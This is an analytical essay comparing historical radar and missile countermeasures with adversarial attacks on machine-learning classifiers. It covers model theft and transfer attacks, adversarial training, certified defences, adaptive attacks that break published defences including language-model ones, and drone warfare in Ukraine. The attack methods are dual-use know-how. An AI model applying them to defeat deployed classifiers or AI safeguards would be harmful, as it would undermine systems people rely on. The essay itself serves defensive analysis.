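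Newer seekers replace the single detector with an array that forms a picture, so they can use the target's shape. A flare may match an aircraft's brightness and colour but not its shape. This method works only when the target covers enough pixels. If an array 128 pixels wide covers 4 degrees, a 15-metre fighter spans about 3 pixels at 10 kilometres and 27 at one kilometre. At long range, the seeker still has to rely mainly on brightness, colour and motion.

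White thought in 2012 that imaging missiles would be the hardest to counter and might require flares and jammers together. Flares could still hide part of the aircraft or confuse the picture, and lasers might eventually become powerful enough to damage the detector, which better recognition software could not fix. MiGFlug, a company blog, wrote in 2026 that the imaging seekers of the American AIM-9X and the European IRIS-T recognise flares and ignore them, but that claim is too strong without test results.

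A trained network is well suited to recognising an aircraft by its shape, but engineers can also write rules to do it. White credits the improvement to detector arrays and fast image processors, and those processors could run either kind of software. He also notes that the details of military infrared technology are classified, so a missile's reputation for ignoring flares is not evidence that it uses a trained network. If a missile does use one, its developers need images of enemy flares as its seeker would record them, from many ranges and angles. They could simulate flares they have never obtained, but they would be guessing at burn time, intensity and separation, which Manclark blamed for the AIM-9P's failure.

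## Captured equipment and stolen models

The American squadron was able to test the AIM-9P against Soviet flares because a Soviet jet had come down in Afghanistan with its flare dispenser on board. A countermeasure has to fit the weapon it counters, so its designer needs facts that the enemy tries to keep secret. For a radar, these are mainly its frequency, pulses and scan. For a guided missile, the designer also has to know how its guidance works and what sets off the warhead.

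In *An Elint Vigil, Unmanned*, a declassified CIA article from the Vietnam War, Soohoo names two surface-to-air missile signals to find out about. (Elint is electronic intelligence, the study of an enemy's radar and missile signals.) The first comes from the proximity fuze, which sets off the warhead near an aircraft. An engineer who knows this signal can build a jammer that makes the warhead explode too early. The second comes from the tracking beacon, which American pods were jamming over North Vietnam by the end of 1967.

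### Listening, and provoking a response

A fuze is much harder to overhear than a radar because it transmits only briefly, and Soviet crews rarely fired the newest SA-2s where Americans could listen. But the crews tested each missile's electronics about every six months, and Soohoo explains that a faint signal leaked out for a few seconds during the test. American engineers built an automatic receiver that could listen around the clock for months and print out any signal that looked like it came from a fuze or a beacon. They first had to guess what such a signal would look like, and Soohoo warned them not to assume that Soviet engineers had made the same choices as American ones.

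Listening to a radar reveals what it transmits, but not how faint an echo it can detect. Poteat (2014), in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, describes how he and other CIA engineers measured this in the early 1960s. Their equipment sent delayed copies of a Soviet radar's signal back to it, as in deception jamming, so that a nonexistent aircraft seemed to fly across its screen. They could make this ghost appear any size. A National Security Agency team monitored Soviet communications to learn which ghosts the operators reported. The smallest ghost they reported indicated both the radar's sensitivity and the operators' skill.

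During the Cuban missile crisis, the team used equipment on a destroyer off the coast to create a false radar image of a fighter flying towards Havana. Cuban fighters went up to intercept it, and when one pilot radioed that he had the intruder in sight and was about to fire, the engineers switched off the signal. The CIA concluded from this work that Soviet radars would detect its new spy plane, the Oxcart, as soon as it came over the horizon.

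Ordinary spying sometimes supplied a missing measurement. To calculate the performance of the Tall King radar, Poteat needed the exact size of its antenna. An American attaché had photographed one on a brick base in East Germany, so the CIA obtained a brick from the local factory to work out the photograph's scale.

### Drones sent out to draw fire

The surest way to record the signals of an SA-2's fuze was to get a missile crew to fire at a target. The US Air Force had prepared drones for this during the confrontation over Cuba. Each drone carried receivers for the missile's signals and a radio link to an aircraft at a safe distance, so the recording would survive the drone's destruction. An amplifier made the drone's radar echo as strong as that of a U-2 spy plane.

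The National Interest's *In 1966, U.S. Air Force Drones Tricked North Vietnamese Missileers* recounts the attempts to record the missiles' fuze signal over North Vietnam. Gunners shot down two drones in August 1965 before any missile crew had fired at them. On the third flight the amplifier failed, and the missile crews ignored the drone. The next two flights recorded some missile signals but not the fuze signal. An engineer traced the problem to overheating, and on 13 February 1966 the last drone of the group relayed the fuze signal just before a missile destroyed it. The Air Force lost five drones over the six flights.

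According to The National Interest, this recording led to a new warning receiver, which the US Navy began fitting to its fighters three months later. American engineers also used the data to design jammers. The fuze signal was probably more useful for the jammers than for the receiver, because a pilot warned only by that signal would have no time to dodge. Later that year another drone carried a Navy jamming device over North Vietnam, and missile crews fired more than ten missiles before they brought it down. This flight involved only one drone, but it tested the device against real missiles and crews.

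### Seizing a radar

On the night of 27–28 February 1942, 120 British paratroopers raided a German radar station at Bruneval on the French coast and took away parts of a Würzburg radar. According to WW2 Days' *Allied Rewards Likely from Radar Station Raid*, two men died and six went missing. Through the raid, British intelligence obtained the radar's main components and learned its frequencies. It also learned that the radar was built in modules, which allowed operators with little technical knowledge to repair it.

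A listening station on the French or English coast could have measured the radar's frequencies, but it could not have revealed the design of the radar's receiver, which transmits nothing. German engineers had matched the receiver's bandwidth closely to the radar's pulses, according to a commentary published with TRE's *Final Technical Report on the German RDF Equipment Captured at Bruneval* (TRE was Britain's main radar laboratory, and RDF an early British name for radar). This lets in the echo with as little noise as possible. American theorists first described the principle in a secret report of 1943.

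The raid's effects are harder to establish. MiGFlug's *The Bruneval Raid* says that the findings contributed directly to the decision to use chaff over Hamburg and that Carpet, a tunable jammer aimed at the Würzburg, followed. The link to Carpet is more convincing, because chaff mainly required knowing the radar's wavelength. Britain also held chaff back for another 17 months after the raid, so anything the raid contributed to it could not save aircraft until then. The historian Boff, in *What did Britain really gain from the daring 1942 Bruneval raid?*, sees little improvement in Bomber Command's casualties as a result of the raid.

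Israel captured Egyptian radars in the 1967 war and used them to find weaknesses in Egypt's air defences. By 1969 the resulting techniques were working less well because Egypt had received newer radars, including the P-12 early-warning radar. Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Air Force* credits the discovery of the P-12 to a sergeant studying photographs of an air strike. He noticed that the aircraft had hit a dummy radar site and that the real radar stood a few kilometres away with no guns around it.

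The Israelis were about to bomb the radar station when someone suggested taking it instead. On the night of 26–27 December 1969, paratroopers captured the station and took it apart, and two helicopters carried the pieces across the Red Sea. The heavier load weighed over four tons, far more than the helicopter could safely lift, and nearly caused a crash. Jewish Virtual Library's *The War of Attrition*, which draws on Israeli Air Force material, states that studying the radar produced new countermeasures and removed a threat to Israel's air superiority over the Suez Canal. This is the winning side's account, and the benefit was limited to the type of radar seized, since Israel still had no jammer for the SA-6 four years later.

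After both raids, the owners also knew exactly what they had lost. The foreign press reported the Israeli raid within a week. Egypt could then have changed its other P-12s or how it used them, though modifying radars takes time and money.

### Trying American flares on a Soviet missile

An air force that has obtained an enemy missile can test its countermeasures on it. The Foreign Technology Division's *Have Cargo Captive Flight Tests* (1974) covers trials of the Soviet Atoll missile from 1969 to 1971. In the flare trials, an F-4 carried the guidance sections of an Atoll and an American Falcon one or five miles behind a B-52 bomber. The bomber released one, two or three flares and turned away. Both missiles stayed on the F-4 while its second crew member watched which way each seeker pointed.

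Every valid flare drop drew the Atoll away from the bomber. The only failure was against the Falcon, with a single flare that burned poorly. But the test was easy because the B-52's engines were running cool, and a flare was about ten times as bright as the whole aircraft in the band the Atoll could detect. By the formula for a simple seeker, the Atoll would point ten-elevenths of the way from the bomber to the flare. The trials therefore gave the Air Force little reason to change its existing flares.

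Another trial in the series compared the Atoll with the Sidewinder, the missile it copied. An infrared countermeasure called the QRC-399 drew the Atoll off its target more quickly than it did the Sidewinder, because the Atoll's seeker could turn faster. The Sidewinder was a good but imperfect substitute for the Atoll.

Real hardware is also awkward to test. The Foreign Technology Division scheduled 12 days for the flare trials, but four produced no results because of bad weather, aircraft maintenance or a broken tape recorder. The Falcon's cooling system gave trouble on several other days.

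### What a thief gains from a trained model

Someone who steals a copy of a trained model has none of these difficulties. The copy gives the same answers as the original, and the thief can test attacks on it offline as many times as they like. The original stays where it was, so its owner may never learn of the theft.

An attacker who can't get a copy of a model has to develop attacks on a substitute and rely on them transferring. Zhang and colleagues measured how much less effective this is. They trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as dogs and ships. It labelled 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it five times, varying what the attacker knew. Each attack used the fast gradient sign method, a simple technique that shifts every pixel by one small step in the direction that increases the model's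 error.

| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The complete model | 65 | 8 |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10 |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15 |
| Training data only | 57 | 16 |
| Neither | 55 | 18 |

The architecture is the network's layout, without the parameter values set by training. Random guessing among ten classes would be right about 10 per cent of the time, so the attackers in the first two rows made the network no more accurate than chance. The attacker in the last row, who had to collect their own pictures and guessed the architecture wrongly, still caused 85 per cent as much damage as the attacker with the complete model. When Zhang and colleagues blurred this attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, the attack lost only two more points.

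Secrecy protects a radar much better than it protects a model, as the Americans found when North Vietnamese missile radars changed bands in 1972. If the results on the CIFAR-10 image dataset carry over to military classifiers, keeping a model out of enemy hands will weaken attacks but not stop them.

These results may not carry over exactly. The pictures are tiny, the network was weak even for CIFAR-10, and both the attack and the model are several years old. All five results are near the bottom of the scale, where a good attack and a very good one can look much the same. A more powerful attack might bring the stolen model's accuracy close to zero and widen the gap. Even the attacker in the last row knew the ten classes and could collect suitable pictures of them. Zhang and colleagues caution that results will vary from case to case and recommend that the US Department of Defense repeat the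 experiment on the models it uses.

The attackers in this experiment could also change the pixels directly. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues attacked models that detect vehicles in aerial images, with full knowledge of those models. Digital changes reduced detection almost to zero, but printed patches on and around a real jeep stopped working once the camera drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres). Secrecy could therefore be more valuable in the field than the table suggests, because an attack that barely works with the full model might fail completely without it. Zhang and colleagues did not test printed patches designed without access to the model.

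Secrecy also makes an attack slower and more expensive. An attacker without the model has to gather pictures, label them and train a substitute, so Zhang and colleagues advise defenders to protect their training data and design details. An army that wants to hide its own tanks can photograph them whenever it likes, but it may find it much harder to obtain pictures like those the enemy's sensors produce, especially if the enemy uses imaging radar instead of a camera.

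### Replacing a stolen model

Replacing a stolen model costs its owner far less than replacing a set of radars. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this that they call shelved models. The owner divides the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and puts one model into service. If the owner has good reason to think that someone has stolen it, they discard it and put another into service. The thief then has only a substitute for the model in use.

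The drawback is that each model learns from less data. Against an attacker with no access, three models each trained on a third of the pictures were 10 to 12 per cent accurate, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all of them. The owner loses 6 to 8 percentage points from the first day. After a theft, the replacement does only 2 to 4 points better than the single model did against an attacker with a complete copy of it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that shelving generally does more harm than good unless the owner has unlimited data, though it may make sense for an owner who thinks theft is very likely.

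The owner could also wait for a theft and then train a new model on all the data. The table suggests that this would achieve little if the new model had the same architecture. The thief's copy would then be a substitute with the same training data and architecture, as in the second row, and accuracy under attack would rise only from 8 to about 10 per cent. Reaching 18 per cent would require fresh training data and a different architecture. German night fighters gained far more from changing frequency when they received the SN-2 radar.

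Any replacement also depends on the owner noticing the theft. The paratroop raid at Bruneval was obvious to the Germans, but copying a model's files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice.

### Drones recovered in Ukraine

An army that sends AI-equipped drones on one-way flights into enemy territory has to assume that the enemy will recover some of them. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service published what it had found in the V2U, a Russian strike drone that it said could search for and select targets on its own. Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* that the drone's computer was a Chinese Leetop model built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial module for running AI programs.

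The V2U drone had only one satellite-navigation receiver, which the intelligence service took as a sign that Russia had given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine's Sumy Oblast* quotes the service's view that the drone probably finds its way by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. The drone also carried a modem that used Ukrainian mobile networks, so the Russians had not given up radio links altogether.

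Later that month the same service examined a new version of the Shahed long-range attack drone that Ukrainian forces had shot down in the Sumy region. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that the drone contained an infrared camera and another Jetson Orin.

These finds help with tracing suppliers and working out how the drones navigate, but they reveal less about the weapon than the parts from Bruneval did. The Würzburg's components largely determined what it could do, whereas a Jetson Orin can run many different models, and the same module turned up in two very different drones. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that the V2U could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its models were well trained, but the hardware alone cannot establish whether they were.

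To find out, analysts would need the trained model from the drone's memory. A crash might have destroyed it, or the manufacturer might have encrypted it. The published findings mostly cover components, and Ukraine would have good reason to keep quiet about any model it had recovered, since Russia could replace the model if it found out.

Jamming sometimes provides enemy equipment to study. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a small Russian drone designed to guide itself over the last part of its flight. Ukrainian electronic warfare brought it down in the Kherson region before it locked on to a target, and a Ukrainian drone unit took it apart and published a video of its findings.

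## General protections and threat-specific patches

Knowledge of one enemy weapon usually leads to a measure against that weapon alone. After American engineers recorded the SA-2's fuze signal, they could build jammers for it, but those jammers would have done nothing against a missile with a different fuze. Other protections work against a whole class of jammers. Monopulse tracking resists any jammer that works by varying its signal strength in time with the radar's scan, even one that nobody has built yet. Weak side lobes reduce jamming from outside the main beam, whatever signal the jammer sends.

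Neither protection is complete, but both are general because the designer can work out which attacks they cover from the physics of the antenna, without knowing about any particular jammer. A threat-specific patch covers only attacks that someone has already seen or guessed.

### How a threat library works

The warning receiver or jammer on a military aircraft relies on a threat library, a stored list of known enemy signals with the response to each. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the US Air Force, calls this way of identifying radars "a memory game". The system measures properties of the incoming pulses, such as their frequency, rate and length, and looks for an entry with the same values. If it finds one, it warns the crew or starts the listed jamming. If it finds only a partial match or none, it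 records the signal for analysts to study later. Operators once looked signals up in printed tables, but US Air Force aircraft now carry the library in a mission data file.

The programmer has to decide how much variation each entry should allow. The Australian magazine ADBR gives the example of a receiver set to warn of any signal between 1.215 and 1.4 gigahertz. Air-surveillance radars use that band, but satellite navigation and ordinary radios do too, so the alarm would sound almost continuously. The programmer therefore narrows the entry to particular kinds of signal, but a narrow entry can miss a real threat. Suppose an entry covers a radar that sends 1,000 to 1,100 pulses a second (the numbers are invented). If the enemy raises the rate to 1,400, the signal no longer matches, even though the radar is still guiding missiles.

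Armed forces plan for this by keeping wartime reserve modes, settings they avoid using in peacetime so that nobody can record them. *Rapid Raven 24-1*, an official US Air Force account by Aronson, describes fast updates as essential for dealing with these modes. Vedula and colleagues add that software-controlled radars can produce new signals during an engagement and switch rapidly between them. Other radars spread their energy so thinly that the signal resembles noise, or transmit signals that are hard to tell from commercial communications. A longer library does not solve this problem, because analysts can't list a signal they have neither recorded nor predicted.

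The software that reads the file also limits what an entry can describe. Changing the software takes much longer than changing the file, so programmers sometimes write entries that trick the system into the right response. Vedula and colleagues warn that these workarounds may conflict with later software updates.

### How long an update takes

The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), the official manual, divides an update into four steps:

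1. Analysts compare new intelligence with what they already hold, by hand or with software that flags differences. Their sources include intercepted signals, photographs and captured equipment.
2. Engineers at a reprogramming centre work out whether the change matters to each type of equipment. They may recommend new data, new software, new hardware, different tactics or no action.
3. The engineers write the new file and test it in a laboratory or by simulation, and in flight if necessary.
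4. The centre sends the file to flying units, whose commanders decide whether to load it.

In an emergency, the centre works around the clock and aims to release the file within 24 hours. For urgent changes, it aims for 72 hours. It releases emergency files before checking that they work with the equipment that loads them.

Both goals are measured from the moment someone validates the need for a change. Vedula and colleagues asked the people who do the work how long each step takes, including the steps before validation. The answers are rough because nobody timed the steps.

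| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Gathering and analysing intelligence on the transmitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Writing a new mission data file | Within a week | 6 months | Intelligence never found |
| Writing new flight software (F-16) | 6 months | 12 months | 3 years |
| Testing (F-16) | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
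| Loading the update | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months or never |

The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, the Air Force unit responsible for most of this work, has since tried to cut the time for an update to three hours. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that the wing used to update the F-15 and B-52 every quarter. After an exercise that March, the wing's commander, Josh Koslov, said more than half of its systems could meet the three-hour target. In a second exercise in October, the help desk alerted the right unit within five to ten minutes, but Smith, in *Warfighting Readiness*, quotes a sergeant who called the reprogramming time itself "variable".

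Progress since then has been uneven. In December 2024, Koslov's successor, Larry Fenner, was looking for tools to automate the work but was "not sold yet" on what he had seen (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*). In April 2025, the Air Force reactivated a squadron to reprogram data for command-and-control and rescue aircraft (DefenseScoop, 2025). That September, Fenner said the wing had in some cases halved the time it took to reprogram waveforms (Breaking Defense, *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development*, 2025). Bomber crews still plan on a yearly cycle, and Lancaster (2025) describes a week-long meeting to set out the next year's mission data files.

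Koslov attributed the three-hour target to an Air Force instruction based on the requirements of joint force commanders, but the wing itself reported that more than half of the systems meet it. The three hours start when the wing receives intelligence on the new threat, so they exclude the time spent collecting the signal, which can range from a day to several years. Faster reprogramming helps aircraft that fly after someone has recorded the signal, but not the first crew to encounter it.

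### Adaptive and cognitive electronic warfare

Vedula and colleagues argue that against the most adaptable radars an update has to take seconds or minutes, which is too little time to consult a base in Florida. They propose cognitive electronic warfare, in which machine learning lets an aircraft analyse an unfamiliar signal and work out a response in flight. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* traces the idea to a 2010 project of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, that tried to use machine learning against radios that adapt to jamming.

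ADBR describes how such a receiver might learn. Over several flights, it records that a signal from a surveillance radar often comes just before one from a missile battery's fire-control radar, and that the aircraft then uses its jammer and flares. It learns that a surveillance signal on its own is fairly harmless but that the sequence is dangerous, and it can then start the countermeasures itself when the sequence occurs.

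This could shorten the time between meeting a new signal and countering it, but the receiver may learn the wrong rule. A missile crew that aimed with an optical sight, as some North Vietnamese crews did from 1968, would not need the fire-control signal, so the receiver would classify the attack as harmless. An enemy that knew how the receiver learned could also operate its radars misleadingly in peacetime. Sue Robertson, an electronic warfare specialist interviewed by ADBR, said such receivers often perform worse than the industry claims. The magazine also points out that armed forces will have far more peacetime than wartime data for training the receivers.

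Koslov said in 2024 that equipment able to make these decisions at the front was "still a few years away". Breaking Defense explains that training the most advanced algorithms takes a warehouse of computers, and that one aircraft may not pick up an unfamiliar signal often enough to analyse it. A working system would be more general than a fixed library because it could respond to signals the library does not list. But it would still produce specific answers, only faster, and would not rule out a whole class of attacks in advance, as monopulse does.

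### Patching a learned system: RAND's reflector test

Owners of learned systems can also patch them against a known attack by adding examples of it to the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this on images from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a detailed picture. They trained a neural network to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in such images. The attacker used a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send radar pulses straight back. A reflector 30 centimetres wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, a hundred times that of the fighter in the earlier jamming example. It appears in the image as a bright spot that can hide what is around it.

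The researchers scored the network by mean average precision, which rewards correct detections and penalises false ones. A detection counts as correct only if the network draws an accurate box around the vehicle and labels its type correctly. The network scored 57 per cent on ordinary images. When the researchers added a simulated reflector to the centre of each vehicle, the score fell to 32 per cent, but reflectors scattered at random made no difference. After they retrained the network on images with centred reflectors, the score rose to 56 per cent.

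Retraining repaired almost all of the damage, but the attacker was not allowed to adapt. An enemy who saw that the trick had stopped working could put the reflectors off-centre, use several, or make them larger. Zhang and colleagues did not test larger reflectors, but they expected a big enough one to obscure the whole scene. Retraining would not help then, because no part of the vehicle would be recognisable in the image. Reflectors also carry a risk for the attacker, because bright spots suggest man-made objects and might prompt someone to send a camera for a closer look.

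The retrained network is therefore much like a threat library with a new entry, but it is harder to check. Adding an entry can leave the others unchanged, while retraining can shift every parameter in a network and change its outputs on images without reflectors. The score of 56 per cent applies only to vehicles with reflectors, so it does not measure those changes.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to protect a model against every attack of a certain kind. The designer first chooses S, the set of changes that the attacker may make to a picture. For CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny pictures that RAND used to measure the value of a stolen model, S usually lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3 per cent. The training program then looks for the parameters that solve

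min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters of the network f, x for a picture, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change. L is the loss, as in ordinary training, and E is the average over all the training pictures. The program works from the inside of the formula outwards:

1. It attacks each picture by looking for the change in S that raises the loss most. It takes several small steps, each in a direction that increases the loss, and trims the result if it goes outside S.
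2. It then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, using the correct labels.
3. It attacks the new network from scratch and repeats the process, because changes that fooled the old network may no longer work.

The attacker therefore gets another move after every repair, which RAND's reflector test did not allow.

A very simple classifier shows how far the protection extends. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier multiplies every value by either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the picture a ship if the total is above zero. The worst change in S moves every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction, which lowers the total by

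3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A picture with a total of 1 is safe from every change in S, including those nobody has thought of. But if the attacker can move each value by 16 steps, the total can fall by 1.93, which is enough for the ship to go unrecognised. The attacker could also change only a twentieth of the values, but by any amount, much as a printed patch does. That can lower the total by up to 1.54, which is also enough.

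Real networks are far more complicated, but their protection also depends on S. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for resistant image models, has separate rankings for different choices of S. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 98 CIFAR-10 models in the ranking that limits the change to each colour value and 20 in one that limits the overall size of the change. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between such measures across ten models.

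Adversarial training also takes much more computing than ordinary training, because the program has to attack every picture repeatedly. It often makes the model less accurate on unaltered pictures.

### Defences with a mathematical guarantee

The attack used in training may miss a harmful change that a better attack would find. A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. One widely used method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and reports the label that the classifier gives most often.

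Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the classifier gives the leading label with a probability of at least pA, and every other label with a probability of at most pB. The reported label then stays the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is below the point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

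The guarantee works because the noisy copies of the original picture largely overlap with those of the altered one, so a small change can't change the classifier's answers much. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the change separates the pictures that get the leading label from the rest. A change of size d then lowers the label's probability from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). With only two labels, the leading one keeps its majority as long as d < σ·Φ⁻¹(pA), which is what the formula gives when pB = 1 − pA.

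With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is about 0.32. On a CIFAR-10 image, that covers changing every colour value by one step out of 255, but not by two. It also doesn't cover changing one black pixel to white, which is a change of 1.7.

More noise can increase R, but only if the classifier still recognises the pictures. The program estimates the probabilities by running the classifier on many noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong and the method may be too slow for a drone. The proof shows only that the label is stable, so if the classifier mistakes a tank for a truck, randomized smoothing can certify the mistake. The guarantee also doesn't cover camouflage nets, a different viewing angle or a convincing decoy. Researchers have developed certificates for some other kinds of change, including small patches, but each applies only to the changes it was designed for.

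### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

If nobody has proved that a defence works, the evidence for it is only as good as the attacks used to test it. The right test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of that defence. Many early defences did well only because their designers had tested them with attacks that were not tailored to them, much as the AIM-9P's designers had tested it against the wrong flares.

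The usual fault was gradient masking. Most attacks calculate which way to change each pixel by measuring how a tiny change affects the loss. If a defence rounds off the colour values first, most tiny changes have no effect, so the calculation can't show the attacker which way to change the pixels. Larger changes can still fool the network. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it while calculating the direction, then check the result on the complete system. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine recent defences relied on effects of this kind, and they broke six completely and one partly. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) calls what followed an "evaluation crisis".

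Researchers responded with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning and that RobustBench uses to rank models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10. The model correctly labels about 94 per cent of unaltered pictures and about 74 per cent of attacked ones. This is a big improvement on the network in RAND's theft experiment, which had no such defence and fell to 8 per cent under a much simpler attack. But the best model still gets about a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong, even though the attacker can change each colour value by only 3 per cent. AutoAttack also runs the same attacks on every model, so its results may overstate the strength of a defence that takes a tailored attack to break.

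Similarly, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in October 2025 that most of the published language-model defences they examined failed against attackers who adapted to them.

Some newer defences aim only to make attacks take more work. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can't see inside a model but can submit pictures and read its confidence in each label. By making small random changes to a picture and seeing how the confidence shifts, the attacker can estimate which direction to change it in. Earlier defences added random noise to the model's answers, which an attacker can average out by asking more often. The paper's defence instead adjusts the confidence figures so that the estimate points the wrong way, while the top label stays the same. The attacker then has to submit more pictures,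 possibly too many to be practical. The weakness in the model remains, and an attacker who develops the attack on a substitute model doesn't need the confidence figures.

### Is any of this as general as monopulse?

Adversarial training and randomized smoothing share one important property with general protections, which is that they cover attacks nobody has tried. But they are designed for changes within a set limit, such as 3 per cent on each colour value, and an enemy can usually exceed that limit without much difficulty. Someone with paint can change a few pixels completely, and the printed patches in RAND's jeep experiment were outside the usual limits. Weak side lobes, by contrast, work against every jammer outside the main beam, and an enemy can't always get a jammer into the beam.

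The protections most like the radar ones change what reaches the network. Zhang and colleagues recommend a model that can identify vehicles when they are very small in the picture, so that the camera can stay far away. They estimate that at long range an attacker would need a patch at least the size of a football field, whatever its pattern. This protection depends on the camera's resolution, which an engineer can calculate.

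Their audio tests suggest another. A program that identified speakers was right 82 per cent of the time, but only 32 per cent when the recordings had a slightly lower sampling rate (the number of sound measurements per second). They suggest converting every recording to the same low rate before it reaches the program. This would remove the difference that the attack relies on, much as monopulse removes the scan that a jammer exploits. However, they did not test it, and it would discard some of the sound.

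Another of their measures, scrambling the pixels of every picture, made attacks much less effective but cut the model's accuracy by 20 per cent. The scrambling also works only while the attacker can't reproduce it, so it is more like a secret frequency than like monopulse.

Training alone does not yet give learned systems a protection as general as monopulse or weak side lobes. The best candidates limit what an attacker can physically do, but designers have to find a new one for each sensor. For most other attacks, the owner still has to notice the problem and issue a patch.

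## How quickly each side adapts: the war in Ukraine

To answer a countermeasure, a military has to notice that a weapon or sensor has stopped working properly, find the cause, design a fix, test it, and get it to the units that need it. The enemy keeps the advantage until those units have the fix.

Zhang and colleagues estimate how long this would take for an AI system under attack. They allow days to weeks to develop a software patch or new tactics, hours to send out the software, and weeks to train people. They call the time needed to detect the attack "highly variable", because it depends on luck, how often people check the system's results, and whether it has statistical alerts. These figures are not measurements, and they include no separate time for testing, which can take many months for aircraft software.

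### Why detection may take longest

An army can easily detect failures that are visible and frequent. If half of its guided shells normally hit, five misses in a row happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, so gunners would notice a collapse in accuracy within a few shots. A small decline is much harder to detect. Observers would have to record the results of about 150 shots to have a four-in-five chance of recognising a fall in the hit rate from 50 to 40 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

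When a surveillance model overlooks a tank, nobody notices the error unless someone re-examines the image. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the enemy hides five vehicles a day from the model and analysts re-examine 1 per cent of the images it has marked as empty. They would find a hidden vehicle once every 20 days on average. One such find would be little evidence that the enemy had learned to fool the model, because the model also overlooks some vehicles in ordinary conditions, so a pattern might take months to emerge. Checking 10 per cent of the images would cut the average wait to two days but take ten times the work.

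Finding the cause of a failure can also be slow. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. It lists several reasons a pilot might lose contact with a drone, including a Russian jammer, a Ukrainian jammer or a hill in the way. One common targeting system, the VGI-9, displays the signal-to-noise ratio on the pilot's screen, and a reading near or below zero points to jamming. No equally simple gauge shows when a neural network has failed to recognize a disguised target.

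### Radio-controlled drones and machine vision

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by watching live video through goggles. A radio link carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot, and a jammer that breaks the link can make the drone crash.

A drone may escape a jammer by changing frequency, but some early American drones in Ukraine could not do this. One was Skydio's X2, which operated on fixed frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming in 2022. Skydio had built it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces met little jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. The company's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine by 2024 while developing a replacement that resists jamming and can navigate without satellites.

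Changing a drone's frequency helps only until jammers cover the new one. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes jammers that flooded the control and video frequencies and became standard around command bunkers and artillery. According to CSIS, portable models protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger, generator-powered ones reach much farther.

Engineers then looked for ways to do without radio. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, and *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses. Others rely on machine vision for the last stretch of the flight. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, reports that Ukrainian forces demonstrated such drones in March 2024. Russian developers presented one, the Tyuvik, that June and announced serial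 production in May 2025.

The New York Times follows one Ukrainian developer, Nazar Bigun, through this change. He began organising the production of FPV drones in early 2023, heard from pilots that fewer were getting through, and co-founded a company, NORDA Dynamics, in 2024. Its Underdog module works as follows:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and places a cursor on it.
2. The pilot switches on "pixel lock", and the software starts tracking that part of the picture.
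3. The software steers the drone into the target, even if the radio link fails.

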